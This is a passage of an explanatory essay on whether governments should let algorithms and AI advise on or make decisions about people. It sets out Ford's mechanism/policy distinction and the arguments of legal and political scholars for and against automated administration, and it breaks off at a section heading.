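# Should algorithms make policy decisions about people, or must those decisions stay with humans?

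## The question and the terms it needs

Governments use software in many of their dealings with individuals. Cameras detect speeding cars, programs calculate benefits and taxes, statistical models score families for risk, and language models have recently begun to answer the public's questions. People disagree about which decisions in this work software may make and which must stay with an official.

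In *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, the computer scientist Bryan Ford (2020) gave one of the bluntest answers. He accepts AI in an electronic sensor that detects a car, measures its speed or checks whether it stopped at a junction, but he wants no AI involved in deciding whether the driver warrants suspicion or whether the highway patrol should stop the car. He would also let software label the houses, trees and roads in an aerial photograph, but not decide or even recommend which neighbourhoods should get more police attention. Because he rules out recommendations too, his claim is much stronger than a rule against machines that decide alone.

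Ford calls sensing the car and labelling the photograph mechanism, by which he means tools and processes that people can put to many different uses. He concedes that no technology is fully neutral, but thinks mechanism should aim to be. Policy, for him, is the choice of how to use such tools on people, and it can't be neutral because it involves picking the right values. He uses the word more broadly than most people, who usually mean a general rule, such as a speed limit. Ford bars AI from "defining, implementing, or enforcing policy", so stopping a particular driver counts as policy, as does setting the limit. His reasons concern the rule of law, bias in past data and self-government.

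### A principle from operating systems

The two words come from the design of operating systems, which share out a computer's processor and memory among other programs. Brinch Hansen (1970), in *The Nucleus of a Multiprogramming System*, complained that most operating systems assumed a single way of working, such as running jobs in batches, and that users who needed another way often found the system hopeless to modify. His group at Regnecentralen in Copenhagen built a small core that could start, stop and remove programs and pass messages between them, but had "no built-in strategy" for sharing out the machine. Higher-level programs supplied the strategies, and a user could replace those programs without changing the core.

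In *HYDRA*, Wulf, Cohen and colleagues (1974) state "separation of mechanism and policy" as a design principle of the operating-system core they built at Carnegie Mellon University. They wrote that the separation leaves complex decisions "in the hands of the person who should make them". In their example of computer security, the core supplies the means of blocking access to a file, and whoever builds on top of the core decides how to use it. *The Abstraction*, a later textbook chapter by Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2019), describes mechanism as the answer to a "how" question (how does the machine switch from one program to another?) and policy as the answer to a "which" question (which program should run now?). No answer to the "which" question suits everybody because, as Hailperin (2005) points out in *Scheduling*, one user wants task A finished quickly while another wants task B.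 Hailperin's example is about as close as the computing literature comes to Ford's point about government.

The analogy is incomplete, though, because in an operating system the policy is itself a program. *The Abstraction* defines policies as algorithms for making decisions. Wulf and colleagues had in mind a system designer who writes the rules in advance and is absent when they run. They separated the layers so that people could change one without rebuilding the other, and the principle does not require a human to make each decision. Ford adds that requirement, and it needs separate arguments. The separation was also incomplete in operating systems. *Policy/Mechanism Separation in Hydra* (Levin, Cohen and colleagues, 1975) describes a core made "(almost) entirely" of mechanisms. A few policy decisions stayed inside it, to arbitrate between conflicting requests for hardware and guarantee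 fairness. Whether policy and mechanism can be separated more cleanly in government is a different dispute.

### The decision chain

A decision chain runs from a sensor to a penalty in five steps: measuring, classifying, inferring, deciding and imposing a consequence. A hypothetical speeding case shows how these steps differ.

A car passes a roadside camera where the limit is 50 km/h. In the measuring step, a radar unit records 61 km/h and the camera takes a picture. Software then reads the number plate and classifies the event as "speeding" because the speed is above the setting at which the camera reports a driver, say 55 km/h. Next, the authority looks up the plate and infers from the register that the registered keeper was driving. Nobody saw the driver, and the inference will be wrong whenever the keeper had lent the car to someone else.

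The next step is to decide on a fine, a warning, or no penalty if, say, the driver was taking an injured child to hospital. Finally, the notice goes out and any fine falls due. The driver may appeal, which sends the case back to the deciding step, where software can also be used. *Justitia ex Machina* is a case study of an AI system for processing traffic-violation appeals at a Dutch court, by researchers who helped build it.

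In these terms Ford lets AI measure and classify, and he forbids it to decide. The inference in the middle is harder to place.

Much of the case was decided before the car arrived. A legislature had chosen the limit of 50, an agency had chosen the setting of 55, and somebody had fixed the size of the fine. Those choices set a rule, which then had to be applied to this driver. Scholars of bureaucracy have long doubted that setting a rule and applying it are easy to separate. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, follow the political scientist Michael Lipsky in treating officials who deal directly with the public as policy makers, because they must constantly decide whether a rule applies and what it means in each case. That supports Ford's broad use of the word "policy".

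Software moves those choices from the official handling the file to the design of the program. Bovens and Zouridis studied Dutch student grants and traffic enforcement, and argued that this shift had happened in agencies like these. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) calls the people who build the systems the new street-level bureaucrats, "although they never see an individual case". So a programmer who only means to apply a rule may end up setting one, and few people will notice.

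The arrangement also lets everyone involved shift the blame. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) describes how Stanford Medical Center's system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines put senior administrators ahead of frontline workers. Staff blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it had carried out the rules that decision-makers gave it.

### Advice and automated decisions

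An automated decision takes effect without an official considering the person's case. Decision support is a score, flag, recommendation or draft given to an official, who then decides. One scheme can contain both. According to Zouridis and colleagues, the computer made 77% of the child-benefit decisions at the Dutch Social Insurance Bank in 2014. Civil servants made the rest, either because the system had flagged a possible fraud risk or because a case had international aspects and the database held too little information about it. The Dutch tax authority's computer decided about 90% of 11 million yearly returns, and fraud-risk rules determined which ones an official would handle.

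A system can be called decision support whether the official contributes a lot or very little. Laws and agencies often require human oversight, meaning that a person can review, correct or refuse the system's output in a particular case. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, threatens this oversight. Ford expects officials to accept recommendations out of laziness, since the system seems right most of the time and will be blamed when it isn't. He therefore treats a recommendation as effectively a decision. Researchers can test whether officials behave this way.

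### Three kinds of system

The word "algorithm" covers many kinds of system. In 2018 New York City convened a task force on automated decision systems, and Levy and colleagues report that its members spent their first several months unable to agree on what the term included, including whether an Excel spreadsheet counted. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into five types by what they allow officials and citizens to do, such as inspect the logic or contest a result. Readers need only three broader groups to follow most of the dispute.

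The oldest group consists of fixed rules that people write as code. The platforms that American states use to determine eligibility for benefits, such as Florida's ACCESS, work this way, and so does a plain speeding fine. In principle, an expert can trace a result back to a rule, although thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow. These systems typically fail because somebody coded a rule wrongly, but a correctly coded rule can still discriminate. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a program that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may deny benefits to women on maternity leave.

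A second group produces statistical scores from past records. Levy and colleagues explain that this involves two algorithms. A training procedure searches old cases for a pattern, and the resulting model applies that pattern to a new person. A risk score is a number that estimates how likely something is, for instance that a defendant will miss a court date. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives families a risk score from 1 to 20 for child abuse or neglect. The tool uses logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each recorded fact by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Auditors can read these weights. A neural network may contain millions of weights, so reading them reveals little, and auditors have to run test cases and examine the outputs. Software that recognises cars or houses in pictures also learns from examples,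 so machine learning falls on both sides of Ford's line.

Language models, the third group, learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and users can then apply them to almost any writing task. An outside company usually builds the model, so the agency cannot inspect or control how it was made. New York's MyCity chatbot, launched to guide business owners through local rules, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model will also give reasons for an answer on request, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that these may not match what produced the answer. Some newer systems connect a language model to other software so that it can carry out a series of steps by itself. Estonia is upgrading its government chatbot, Bürokratt, toward this kind of system.

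Whether an argument applies to a system depends on the kind of system it is. Ford was writing about machine learning, and his complaint about opaque algorithms built from data doesn't obviously apply to a speeding fine that follows from a fixed rule. Such a fine involves no learning, at least after the camera has read the plate, but it may still be a fully automated decision. Scholars often switch between kinds of system. In a study of 91 much-cited papers on AI in government, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31% motivated their work with one type of system and then studied another, and that 41% drew conclusions broader than their own system could support.

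### Discretion and error

Discretion is an official's lawful freedom to choose between outcomes in a particular case. Dutch student grants before computerization show its good and bad sides. Bovens and Zouridis describe officials who knew their students and sometimes rang to ask how they were doing, but also a head of department who saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford to pay for an education. Women could get less than men, on the grounds that they could sew their own clothes. Two students in the same situation might get different amounts. Such unwanted variation between decisions on similar cases is called noise. A program that applies a fixed rule removes noise, but it also removes the exception for the trip to the hospital unless someone wrote that exception into the rule.

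Software also makes mistakes, and three terms help to describe them. A threshold is the score or reading above which a system flags someone, like the 55 km/h in the speeding case. A false positive is a flag on someone who doesn't have the property being checked for. The base rate is the share of people checked who have that property.

The base rate has an effect that surprises most people. Suppose an agency runs 100,000 benefit claims through a program that flags 90% of the fraudulent ones and only 5% of the honest ones. If 1% of claims are fraudulent, the program flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 honest claims. About 85% of all the flags therefore fall on honest people, from a program that clears 95% of them. If the base rate were 20%, the same program would raise 18,000 correct flags and 4,000 false ones, and the false share would drop to about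 18%. In general, with a base rate *b*, a share *d* of guilty cases that the program catches and a share *f* of innocent cases that it flags by mistake:

false share of flags = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *d* × *b*]

A higher threshold spares more honest claimants but also lets more fraud through. There is no formula for how many honest people an agency may trouble in order to catch one cheat.

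### What evidence can and can't settle

Santa Clara County in California has a tool that predicts which homeless people will cost public services the most in the coming year, so that the county can house them first. We can check the predictions against records, but that won't tell us whether cost is the right reason to house one person before another. Levy and colleagues call the choice to rank people by cost an ethical decision, and note that it could give lower priority to young people, who cost less now but may suffer more over a lifetime.

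Ford's case divides in a similar way. He predicts that officials will approve recommendations without scrutiny, which could turn out to be false. He also holds that an AI can never represent the governed because it isn't human, and no measurement of accuracy could support or refute that claim.

Different kinds of evidence therefore support different conclusions. Laws and rulings show what a society has committed itself to and what officials must obey for now, though a legislature can be wrong. Past records let researchers compare officials with a formula on the same cases, but only on the goal that somebody measured. The records also lack some outcomes. Nobody knows, for example, whether a defendant whom the judge kept in jail would have come to court. Experiments can isolate how people respond to a machine's advice, but usually with less at stake than in a real office. Systems in daily use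 involve real stakes, but other things change at the same time, so it's hard to identify the software's effect. Failures show how harm came about and how long it took anyone to stop it, but researchers can't calculate a failure rate from them because nobody records uneventful cases as carefully.

Surveys differ from the other evidence because how much they count depends on the theory one starts from. Someone who thinks the better process is the one that makes fewer errors will see public dislike of an accurate tool as a practical obstacle. Someone who starts from self-government, as Ford does, will see what the governed are willing to accept as part of the answer.

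## Arguments that decisions about people belong to humans

In *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, Ford gives four arguments for keeping AI out of policy. Two concern what a machine learns from data, so they depend on the kind of AI he had in mind in 2020. The other two are based on the rule of law and self-government, and parts of them would apply to any machine. Lawyers and philosophers have made further arguments, several of which also apply to a simple rule written as code.

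### Rules that people can read

Ford first argues that the rule of law requires a government to act on public rules that people can understand and contest. Machine learning, he says, derives a decision procedure from a dataset, and nobody can state that procedure as a rule with reasons behind it. He concludes that a government that lets such a procedure decide whom to investigate has abandoned the rule of law. He adds that it would let officials avoid working out what their rules should be and answering for the results.

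The second premise fits a neural network better than a score such as Allegheny County's, because auditors can read the weights in the county's tool. But Ford also wants a reason why a fact should count at all, which the weights don't provide. The argument doesn't apply to a fixed rule in code, provided that the agency publishes the rule and the program follows it. It is harder to tell whether the argument applies to language models. A 2026 model is at least as opaque as the systems Ford criticised, but it will generate written reasons for any decision, and whether those would satisfy him depends on what purpose he thinks reasons should serve.

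Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, deny that AI is necessarily opaque, citing a large literature and established standards on transparency. They blame gaps in accountability on choices that designers and agencies made. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, shares Ford's view that opacity damages a system's authority however accurate the system is, but he doesn't think every output has to be traceable. Where an agency can't explain individual decisions, he would have it publish what the system should and shouldn't do, give people plain-language reasons when the stakes are high, and let them contest the result.

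Waldman (2019), in *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, distrusts procedural remedies because he expects companies to use them to serve their own interests. He wants independent auditors to test the model itself, and he would treat a system that fails as illegitimate. Even a critic this severe therefore proposes a test that some systems could pass. Such an audit can show how often a program wrongly refuses people, but a woman whose claim was refused can't learn from it which fact to dispute. Ford's argument seems strongest for decisions that a person needs to contest on the facts of her own case.

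### What a machine learns from the past

The second argument is about bias. Ford's premises are that every dataset about people contains biases in more respects than anyone can list, that an agency can correct only the ones it has thought to check, and that a model will learn the rest. He concludes that automation fixes these mistakes in place, because no official remains who might notice them. (He grants that officials are biased too, but expects one of them to spot the problem eventually.)

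Waldman retells an example that fits the premises well. Researchers gave a program labelled pictures of dogs and wolves, and it sorted many new pictures correctly. It had learned to detect snow, which appears more often behind wolves than dogs, and it labelled any picture with snow "wolf". Hardly anyone would have put snow on a list of biases to check for. But the example comes from a paper about explaining what such programs do, and people did find the mistake.

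Even with machine learning, whether anyone notices a bias depends on who is looking. An agency can test a model by running thousands of files through it twice, changing only the claimant's sex, but it needs staff who will run such checks and object to what they find. Schmitz and Bryson, who reject much of the pessimism about AI in government, come close to Ford on this point. They draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka's idea that civil servants with different moral outlooks correct one another, question instructions and sometimes blow the whistle, and they warn that AI may reduce this variety of outlooks.

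Language models also learn from what people have written, so Ford's premises about bias apply to them. A fixed rule can discriminate too, as the program that penalised maternity leave did, but anyone who reads the rule may notice the discrimination. His worry that no official remains to notice a problem applies equally to language models and fixed rules, since a badly coded rule can also run for years in an office that has laid off its caseworkers.

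The third argument is that machine learning relies only on records of the past, so an agency that lets it decide treats the past as the right guide to the future. Past societies were deeply flawed, and a government that learns only from them can't improve on them. Ford also expects such systems to single out unusual people, including those who are unusual in harmless or admirable ways, and so to push everyone towards the average.

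Ford doesn't distinguish between two kinds of model. A model that learns from officials' old decisions to grant or refuse benefits does treat those decisions as correct, but one that predicts who will miss a court date doesn't, because the court still has to decide what to do about the prediction. It could jail the defendant or send her a reminder the day before. Ford's complaint is a much better argument against imitating officials than against predicting events. It still applies partly to predictions, since records of what happened partly reflect old decisions too. For example, police find more crime where they patrol more.

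A language model can apply a new written rule without new training, so a legislature can change a rule without waiting for new data. But the model still interprets words such as "reasonable" based on what people wrote before. Fixed rules come from the past only in the sense that all legislation does, and a legislature can repeal them.

### Would a readable rule book help?

Engineers might try to answer the first three arguments with explainable AI, in which the software produces a rule book that people can read. Ford thinks this wouldn't justify AI in policy even if it worked. Thousands of rule books might satisfy the criteria an agency sets, and software that learns from data will pick the one that fits the training data most closely, including its mistakes. A varied group of people arguing about the rules will make new mistakes, but will sometimes find a better principle than the old one.

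Ford's premise also supports the opposite conclusion. If thousands of rule books meet the criteria, the agency doesn't have to take the one that the software ranks first. It can request several, publish them, and let a legislature amend and adopt one, so that people make the rule. Ford would still object, because he compares AI's influence on policy to a foreign power's influence on a sovereign nation and wants it to be just as illegal. That seems hard to defend for a rule that elected people have read, changed and voted on, because the rule would then be public, intelligible and open to challenge, as he asked in his first argument.

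### Dahl's case against guardians

Ford's fourth argument is that delegating any policy decision to AI puts people under a guardian that will sooner or later act against them. Ford reasons that only the governed are well placed to decide what is in their interests, and that an AI isn't one of them and they can't hold it to account. Ford adds that the AI's goals will never match their interests exactly, and that their interests change while its dataset stays the same.

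He credits this to the political scientist Robert Dahl. In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) discusses the proposal, best known from Plato's *Republic*, that experts devoted to the common good should rule. Dahl regards this proposal as the main rival to democracy, partly because its supporters can accept that everyone's interests matter equally. They claim only that some people know much better than others how to serve those interests. They argue that since everybody already relies on doctors and pilots, government should be handed to experts as well.

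Dahl thinks the analogy fails. A patient may follow her doctor's advice, but she still decides whether to have the treatment. The state, unlike a doctor, enforces its decisions with prison. Governing also requires ethical judgements that no science supplies, such as how much the young should pay for benefits for the old, or how many miners' jobs to give up to protect a wilderness. Even if some group had all the necessary knowledge, its members would have to resist the temptations of power, and Dahl expects them to give in within a few years or generations. He also asks who would choose the first guardians and how anyone would get rid of bad ones.

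In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture given in Chile, Dahl (1985) applied the argument to nuclear strategy, where the case for leaving decisions to experts looks unusually strong. He pointed out that whether a risk is acceptable depends on the costs, benefits and probabilities, and also on one's attitude to risk. Knowing a lot about missiles doesn't qualify anyone to decide what that attitude should be, and Dahl thought such specialisation might even dull a person's moral sensitivity. Statistical expertise likewise can't settle what threshold a fraud-detection program should use, though that is a much smaller decision.

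This part of Dahl's case applies to any machine. A language model that writes well about the claims of the young and the old is in the same position as an expert who does. Dahl's point about corruption is harder to apply, since software has no love of money or power, although its owners may. Ford thinks an AI guardian is more dangerous than a human one because it feels no guilt and never dies. A minister can switch off a bad program more easily than a people can depose a despot, unless the agency can no longer work without the program. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a provider might go bankrupt or lose interest in the product, and that a government that depends on the system is open to blackmail.

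Still, Dahl's argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one Ford draws from it. Dahl objects to ceding final control over major decisions to experts, but not to delegating "certain subordinate decisions" to them. Fining a driver for breaking a speed limit that parliament set looks like a subordinate decision. On Dahl's reasoning, the speed camera would become a guardian only if citizens could no longer change the limit, overturn the fine or have the camera taken down. Ford could answer that thousands of small decisions add up to a policy that nobody voted for, as scholars of bureaucracy have said about human officials. This is a good answer, but it supports closely supervising the whole pattern of decisions, whether humans or algorithms make them.

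A benefits officer doesn't represent claimants, and voters never chose her, so Ford's objection that an AI can't represent the governed applies to her too. Schmitz and Bryson argue that her decisions are legitimate because a chain of responsibility runs from her through her superiors to elected politicians. Everyone in the chain has to care about rewards and penalties, so an AI can't be a member, but the members can use one as a tool and answer for it. If they're right, the fourth argument counts against a system when the chain is broken. That would include a fixed rule in a program so old that nobody at the agency dares to change it.

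### Law made by programmers

Ford's first argument is only a weak objection to published rules written in code. *Technological Due Process* (Citron 2008) makes a stronger one. Under American law, an agency making a general rule has to announce the proposal and let the public comment, and when it decides about one person, that person is entitled to notice and a hearing. Citron argues that automated systems make rules and decide individual cases at the same time, without the safeguards for either. Programmers routinely alter rules when coding them, and the result is in effect a new law that neither the public nor elected officials had any chance to see.

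Code also affects which rules an agency considers. Citron cites someone who worked for legal services in Massachusetts as saying that computer specialists there talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. Rules that leave room for discretion are especially hard to code, so agencies may drop them for reasons unrelated to their merits.

A hearing may not repair the harm done by a program's mistake. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefit. Finding out how a program reached its result may take an expensive expert. The expert is paid once, but everyone whose case the program got wrong benefits a little. A judge considering one claimant therefore weighs the whole cost against a small part of the benefit, and will probably refuse to order the expert.

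These arguments concern how agencies introduce software, and better procedure could answer most of them. Citron herself proposes quality control and more openness about the rules inside the systems. If an agency published its code, invited comments, tested the program before launch and recorded every step in each decision (systems in Colorado and Texas kept no such record), it would answer most of the objection, even though no human would be making the decisions. The remedy is less clear for language models. An agency can give the model the text of the statute, so no programmer has to translate it, but the model still has to interpret the text, and that interpretation isn't written in code that the public could comment on.

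Calo and Citron (2021), in *The Automated Administrative State*, go further and question the authority of the agencies themselves. They argue that people accept unelected bodies holding so much power because those bodies have expertise and can respond quickly to new conditions. An agency that automates gives up both, in their view, and so loses the justification for its existence. This argument applies to fixed rules as much as to machine learning. They don't want to ban the technology, but they would have agencies adopt a tool only when it strengthens what justifies their power.

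In *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, Coglianese (2021) argues that machine learning could often pass that test and, used responsibly, might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than agencies do now. The disagreement seems to depend on what staff can still do once the system is running. A tax office whose economists built a model, understand its weak points and can overrule it has arguably added to its expertise, while one that bought a model and dismissed its economists has lost some. Abiri would add that good performance doesn't secure public acceptance. He notes that social media platforms gave far more people a way to speak, yet the public still questioned a few companies' right to set the rules. His example may exaggerate the problem for a government department, because nobody elected those private firms, even indirectly.

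### Could the judge stand in the defendant's place?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that, in a democracy, anyone who judges others should be open to being judged in the same way. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror and a defendant could have been in each other's place, so both can see the verdict as something that citizens do under rules they have imposed on themselves. A machine has no freedom or property to lose, and they think the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their argument doesn't depend on machines' errors, bias or opacity. They would keep human judgement even if machines became better in every measurable respect, so improvements between 2020 and 2026 don't affect the argument.

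The role-reversal argument is weaker for fixed rules than it first appears. Legislators who set a speed limit drive on the same roads, so they are subject to the rule even if a computer applies it. Some human judges also violate the principle. An immigration judge who is a citizen will never face deportation, yet few people would call her rulings undemocratic for that reason. In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that democracy needs role reversal among human judges, but only because it serves other ends, which he argues AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, a human judge who is exempt from the law may be tempted to abuse her position, while a machine might not be. That reply works only if role reversal is a safeguard. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that it has value in itself, and it's hard to see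 what evidence could settle the disagreement.

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale argues in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) that, in all but trivial or routine cases, a person should have the right to explain her case, get a judgement from a human, hear the reasons and appeal. He knew of no highest court that had ruled on whether a human must hear the case. He infers the requirement from existing cases, which all involved humans facing other humans. This is weak support, because those courts had no occasion to rule on whether a machine could take the human's place.

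Pasquale's better argument is that someone who loses her benefits or goes to prison is owed a hearing by a person who can understand what that would be like. A program, he says, can only imitate that understanding. He also thinks people should not be able to sell this right. In his hypothetical, a state offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a machine-learning program read their social media accounts and end their benefits without appeal. Someone who lives on disability benefits may not be able to afford to refuse $20, so her agreement is poor evidence that the bargain is fair. This is a reply to libertarians, who would object that claimants may judge for themselves whether the money is worth it.

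The computer scientist Reuben Binns has defended human judgement on another ground, individual justice, which requires someone to assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. A risk score can't do that, because it generalises from other cases. A fixed rule can't either, since its author had to decide in advance which facts would matter.

Language models have weakened this argument somewhat. A driver can now write that he was taking an injured child to hospital, and a model can take that into account even if the form has no box for it. The model interprets the letter using patterns in other people's writing, but an experienced caseworker who senses that something is wrong with a claim is also drawing on earlier claims. Officials therefore don't deliver individual justice if it means never generalising, and machines may be able to provide some of it if it means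 considering whatever turns out to be relevant. Pursuing individual justice can also lead to unequal treatment, as the Dutch student grants showed.

In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) returned to their argument and claimed that nobody could automate mercy, even in principle. They say a humane legal system needs mercy, which comes more easily to a judge who could have been in the defendant's place. A program can reduce a sentence, but they would presumably say that this isn't mercy, because the program forgives nobody. However, the length of the sentence probably matters more to the defendant than the state of mind behind it. A court could also let software propose a penalty and allow a judge to reduce it but never increase it. That would leave mercy to a human and give a person the last word in serious cases, as Henderson and Brennan-Marquez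 want, but software would still be part of the decision.

### The value of patchy enforcement

Police miss most offences and overlook some of those they see. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, argue that this has value, because legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that enforcement would be lenient and incomplete. If police catch one speeding driver in a thousand and the fine is €100, speeding costs a driver ten cents a time on average. A camera that catches everyone raises the cost to €100 a time, although no legislator has voted for a harsher law.

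The paper divides enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and proposes that an agency that automates one of these should preserve some inefficiency in another. For example, a city with red-light cameras might have an officer review each case before the ticket goes out. The cameras often already allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds after the light turns red.

A legislature could, however, be lenient openly by cutting the fine or writing a wider tolerance into the rule. When leniency depends on which officer is on patrol, some drivers benefit and others don't, for reasons that nobody writes down. Ford's first argument for keeping humans in charge also conflicts with this one. He wants officials to follow clear rules that people can read in advance and that apply equally to everyone, while Hartzog and colleagues want officials to be free to let people off. Some discretion makes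 sense because lawmakers can't foresee every good excuse, but that is a much weaker claim than that a law should go mostly unenforced.

The argument for preserving inefficiency applies even to systems that don't use machine learning. A camera with a fixed rule can enforce a speed limit almost perfectly, and a language model that weighed drivers' excuses would reduce some penalties but not the number of tickets. The argument also doesn't require a human to decide, because a deliberately slow or limited machine would preserve inefficiency too.

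### Do a language model's reasons count?

Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, discusses press reports that Nevada's unemployment agency planned to use a Google cloud service in appeals. The software would write an analysis of the hearing transcript and the evidence, and recommend that the agency approve, deny or modify the claim. At least one human referee would review the recommendation. If she agreed, she would sign it and issue it as the decision. Otherwise, she would revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. According to one report, a ruling would take five minutes instead of three hours.

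Written reasons have several uses in such an appeal. They show the claimant what to dispute, and they let a court compare the ruling with the law and the evidence. A language model's text can do both if it is accurate. Reasons also record why the official decided as she did, and the model's text is unreliable for this because it may not match what actually produced the recommendation. Finally, reasons are a sign that somebody has thought about the case. Pasquale cares most about this last use, but he accepts automation for simple, low-stakes matters, such as a fishing licence or a car filmed passing a red light, as long as people can appeal to a human. Ford's ban on AI in enforcement is much broader.

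For more serious decisions, Pasquale relies on an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*. A minister had to consider written representations about a development on land sacred to First Nations women, but he read a summary instead. The judges held that he had to know what was in the representations and form his own view of them. By that standard, a referee who reads only the model's account of the hearing hasn't considered the appeal, however good the account is.

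The obvious reply is that judges have long signed drafts by their clerks. Pasquale answers that a clerk reasons about a world she has experienced, whereas a language model only predicts the next word. This isn't his best point, because the claimant mainly needs to know whether the referee examined the evidence, which doesn't depend on the drafter's experience of life. Whether a clerk or a model wrote the draft, its reasons become the referee's if she knows the file, agrees with the draft and could defend it, but not if she signs without checking. The model's reasons can therefore count, but only through the referee's review, and the five-minute figure makes it doubtful that she would do enough. In that time, a referee who had held the hearing might spot an error, but one who had only the transcript could hardly read it.

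A language model, like a good lawyer, can also write an equally fluent ruling for the other side, so a convincing ruling is poor evidence of a correct result. The agency could run the same file through the software several times, with small changes in wording, to see whether the recommendation stays the same.

Factual mistakes are the more immediate danger. Pasquale mentions two American federal judges whose staff used generative AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and included made-up quotations from defendants. Experts on the Nevada plan told reporters that a district court there can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's. If the software misreported what a witness said and the referee signed the ruling anyway, the court might have to let the error stand.

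## Arguments for letting algorithms advise or decide

Supporters of automation complain that critics judge software against an ideal official, who reads every file and has no prejudices. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, compare it with actual officials instead. They argue that government already runs on algorithms, those of the human brain and those of collective procedures such as passing a law or holding a hearing. These are complex, hard to inspect and prone to bias, which are the faults critics find in software. An agency should therefore ask whether its existing human processes or software would do a given task better. Calling a brain an algorithm is debatable, but the argument works equally well if one says that officials make mistakes for reasons nobody can see.

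### The comparison with real officials

*Assessing Automated Administration*, a book chapter also by Coglianese and Lai (2022), gives a longer list of those mistakes. People can keep only a few facts in mind at once, they get tired, and they favour evidence for what they already believe. Groups often make this worse, because members keep quiet to preserve agreement or leave the work to others. The chapter's examples include the failed American attempt to overthrow Cuba's government in 1961 and the 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed all seven crew members.

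Coglianese and Lai don't claim that AI would have prevented these disasters, and the examples fit their argument badly. Machine learning needs many similar past cases, which don't exist for a decision like invading Cuba. Their case is stronger for routine work, such as disability claims, where the result can depend on which official handles the claim. Delay is also a problem in routine work. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, they mention that the American tax agency estimated in early 2022 that it still had a backlog of up to 35 million returns. The agency planned to hire as many as 10,000 people to deal with it.

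A simple comparison with the status quo also leaves out the option of hiring more people. New software may easily outperform an understaffed office but do worse than the same office with more staff and better forms. Coglianese and Lai answer that training and supervising people can be costly or ineffective. That is sometimes true, but an agency would have to check, since the money for the software could have paid for the staff.

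Refusing to use software can also harm people. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to human choices, which found defective pipes far less often, so some residents went on drinking from pipes the city had missed. This is an easier case than a benefit claim because the tool assessed pipes, not people.

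### When machine learning suits a task

In their chapter, Coglianese and Lai give four preconditions for agencies to use machine learning, and they say agencies should avoid it where any of these is largely unmet.

An agency that uses an algorithm needs enough money, computing power and skilled people to build, test and oversee it. The agency also needs a goal it can state mathematically. "Be fair" is too vague, so the agency would have to say, for instance, that approvals should match each racial group's share of the applicants, and how much accuracy it would give up to achieve this. It also needs plenty of relevant data. Records of many people's DNA can help to match a sample from a crime scene, but no dataset can establish whether a defendant drove a red Corvette through a certain junction on 23 July. Finally, the data must resemble the cases to which the agency applies the model. A model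 that forecasts employment well in ordinary years may fail in a pandemic, although Coglianese and Lai point out that human forecasters may fail then too.

A system that meets all four conditions must still improve on the existing process. Coglianese and Lai would judge improvement by the system's results, how it treats its users, and its effects on everyone else. They say a postal service might accept a few more missorted letters in return for much lower costs, but nobody should make that trade when looking for safety risks on oil rigs.

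Of the four conditions, a precise goal is the hardest to meet, because people must agree on what a decision is for before they can judge which decision is better. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object that comparing people with machines is like comparing "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones". They argue that software changes the decision itself by giving more weight to whatever an agency can count. They compare this to the magazine rankings of American law schools, which reduce each school to a position on a list. A social worker who visits a family, for example, may notice how the parents talk to their child, which no database records. If researchers compared her with a risk score on how well each predicted whether the child later entered care, they would be testing only one of the things she was trying to judge.

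Coglianese and Lai reasonably answer that an official with several unstated goals is also trading them off, and the public can't dispute a trade-off that nobody has written down. Writing a goal for software forces the agency to commit itself. But this helps only if the written goal is the right one, and an agency under pressure will be tempted to choose a goal it already has data for. Where much of what matters isn't in the records, the argument supports giving an official the score as one piece of information, but not letting the score decide.

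Language models loosen these conditions. An agency can ask a model in plain words whether a driver's excuse is reasonable, without defining "reasonable" or collecting old cases to train it. But Coglianese and Lai had argued that machine learning could make government more accountable precisely because its goals have to be explicit, and language models remove that safeguard. The agency would also still need a large set of well-decided cases to test the model's answers.

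### The argument from noise

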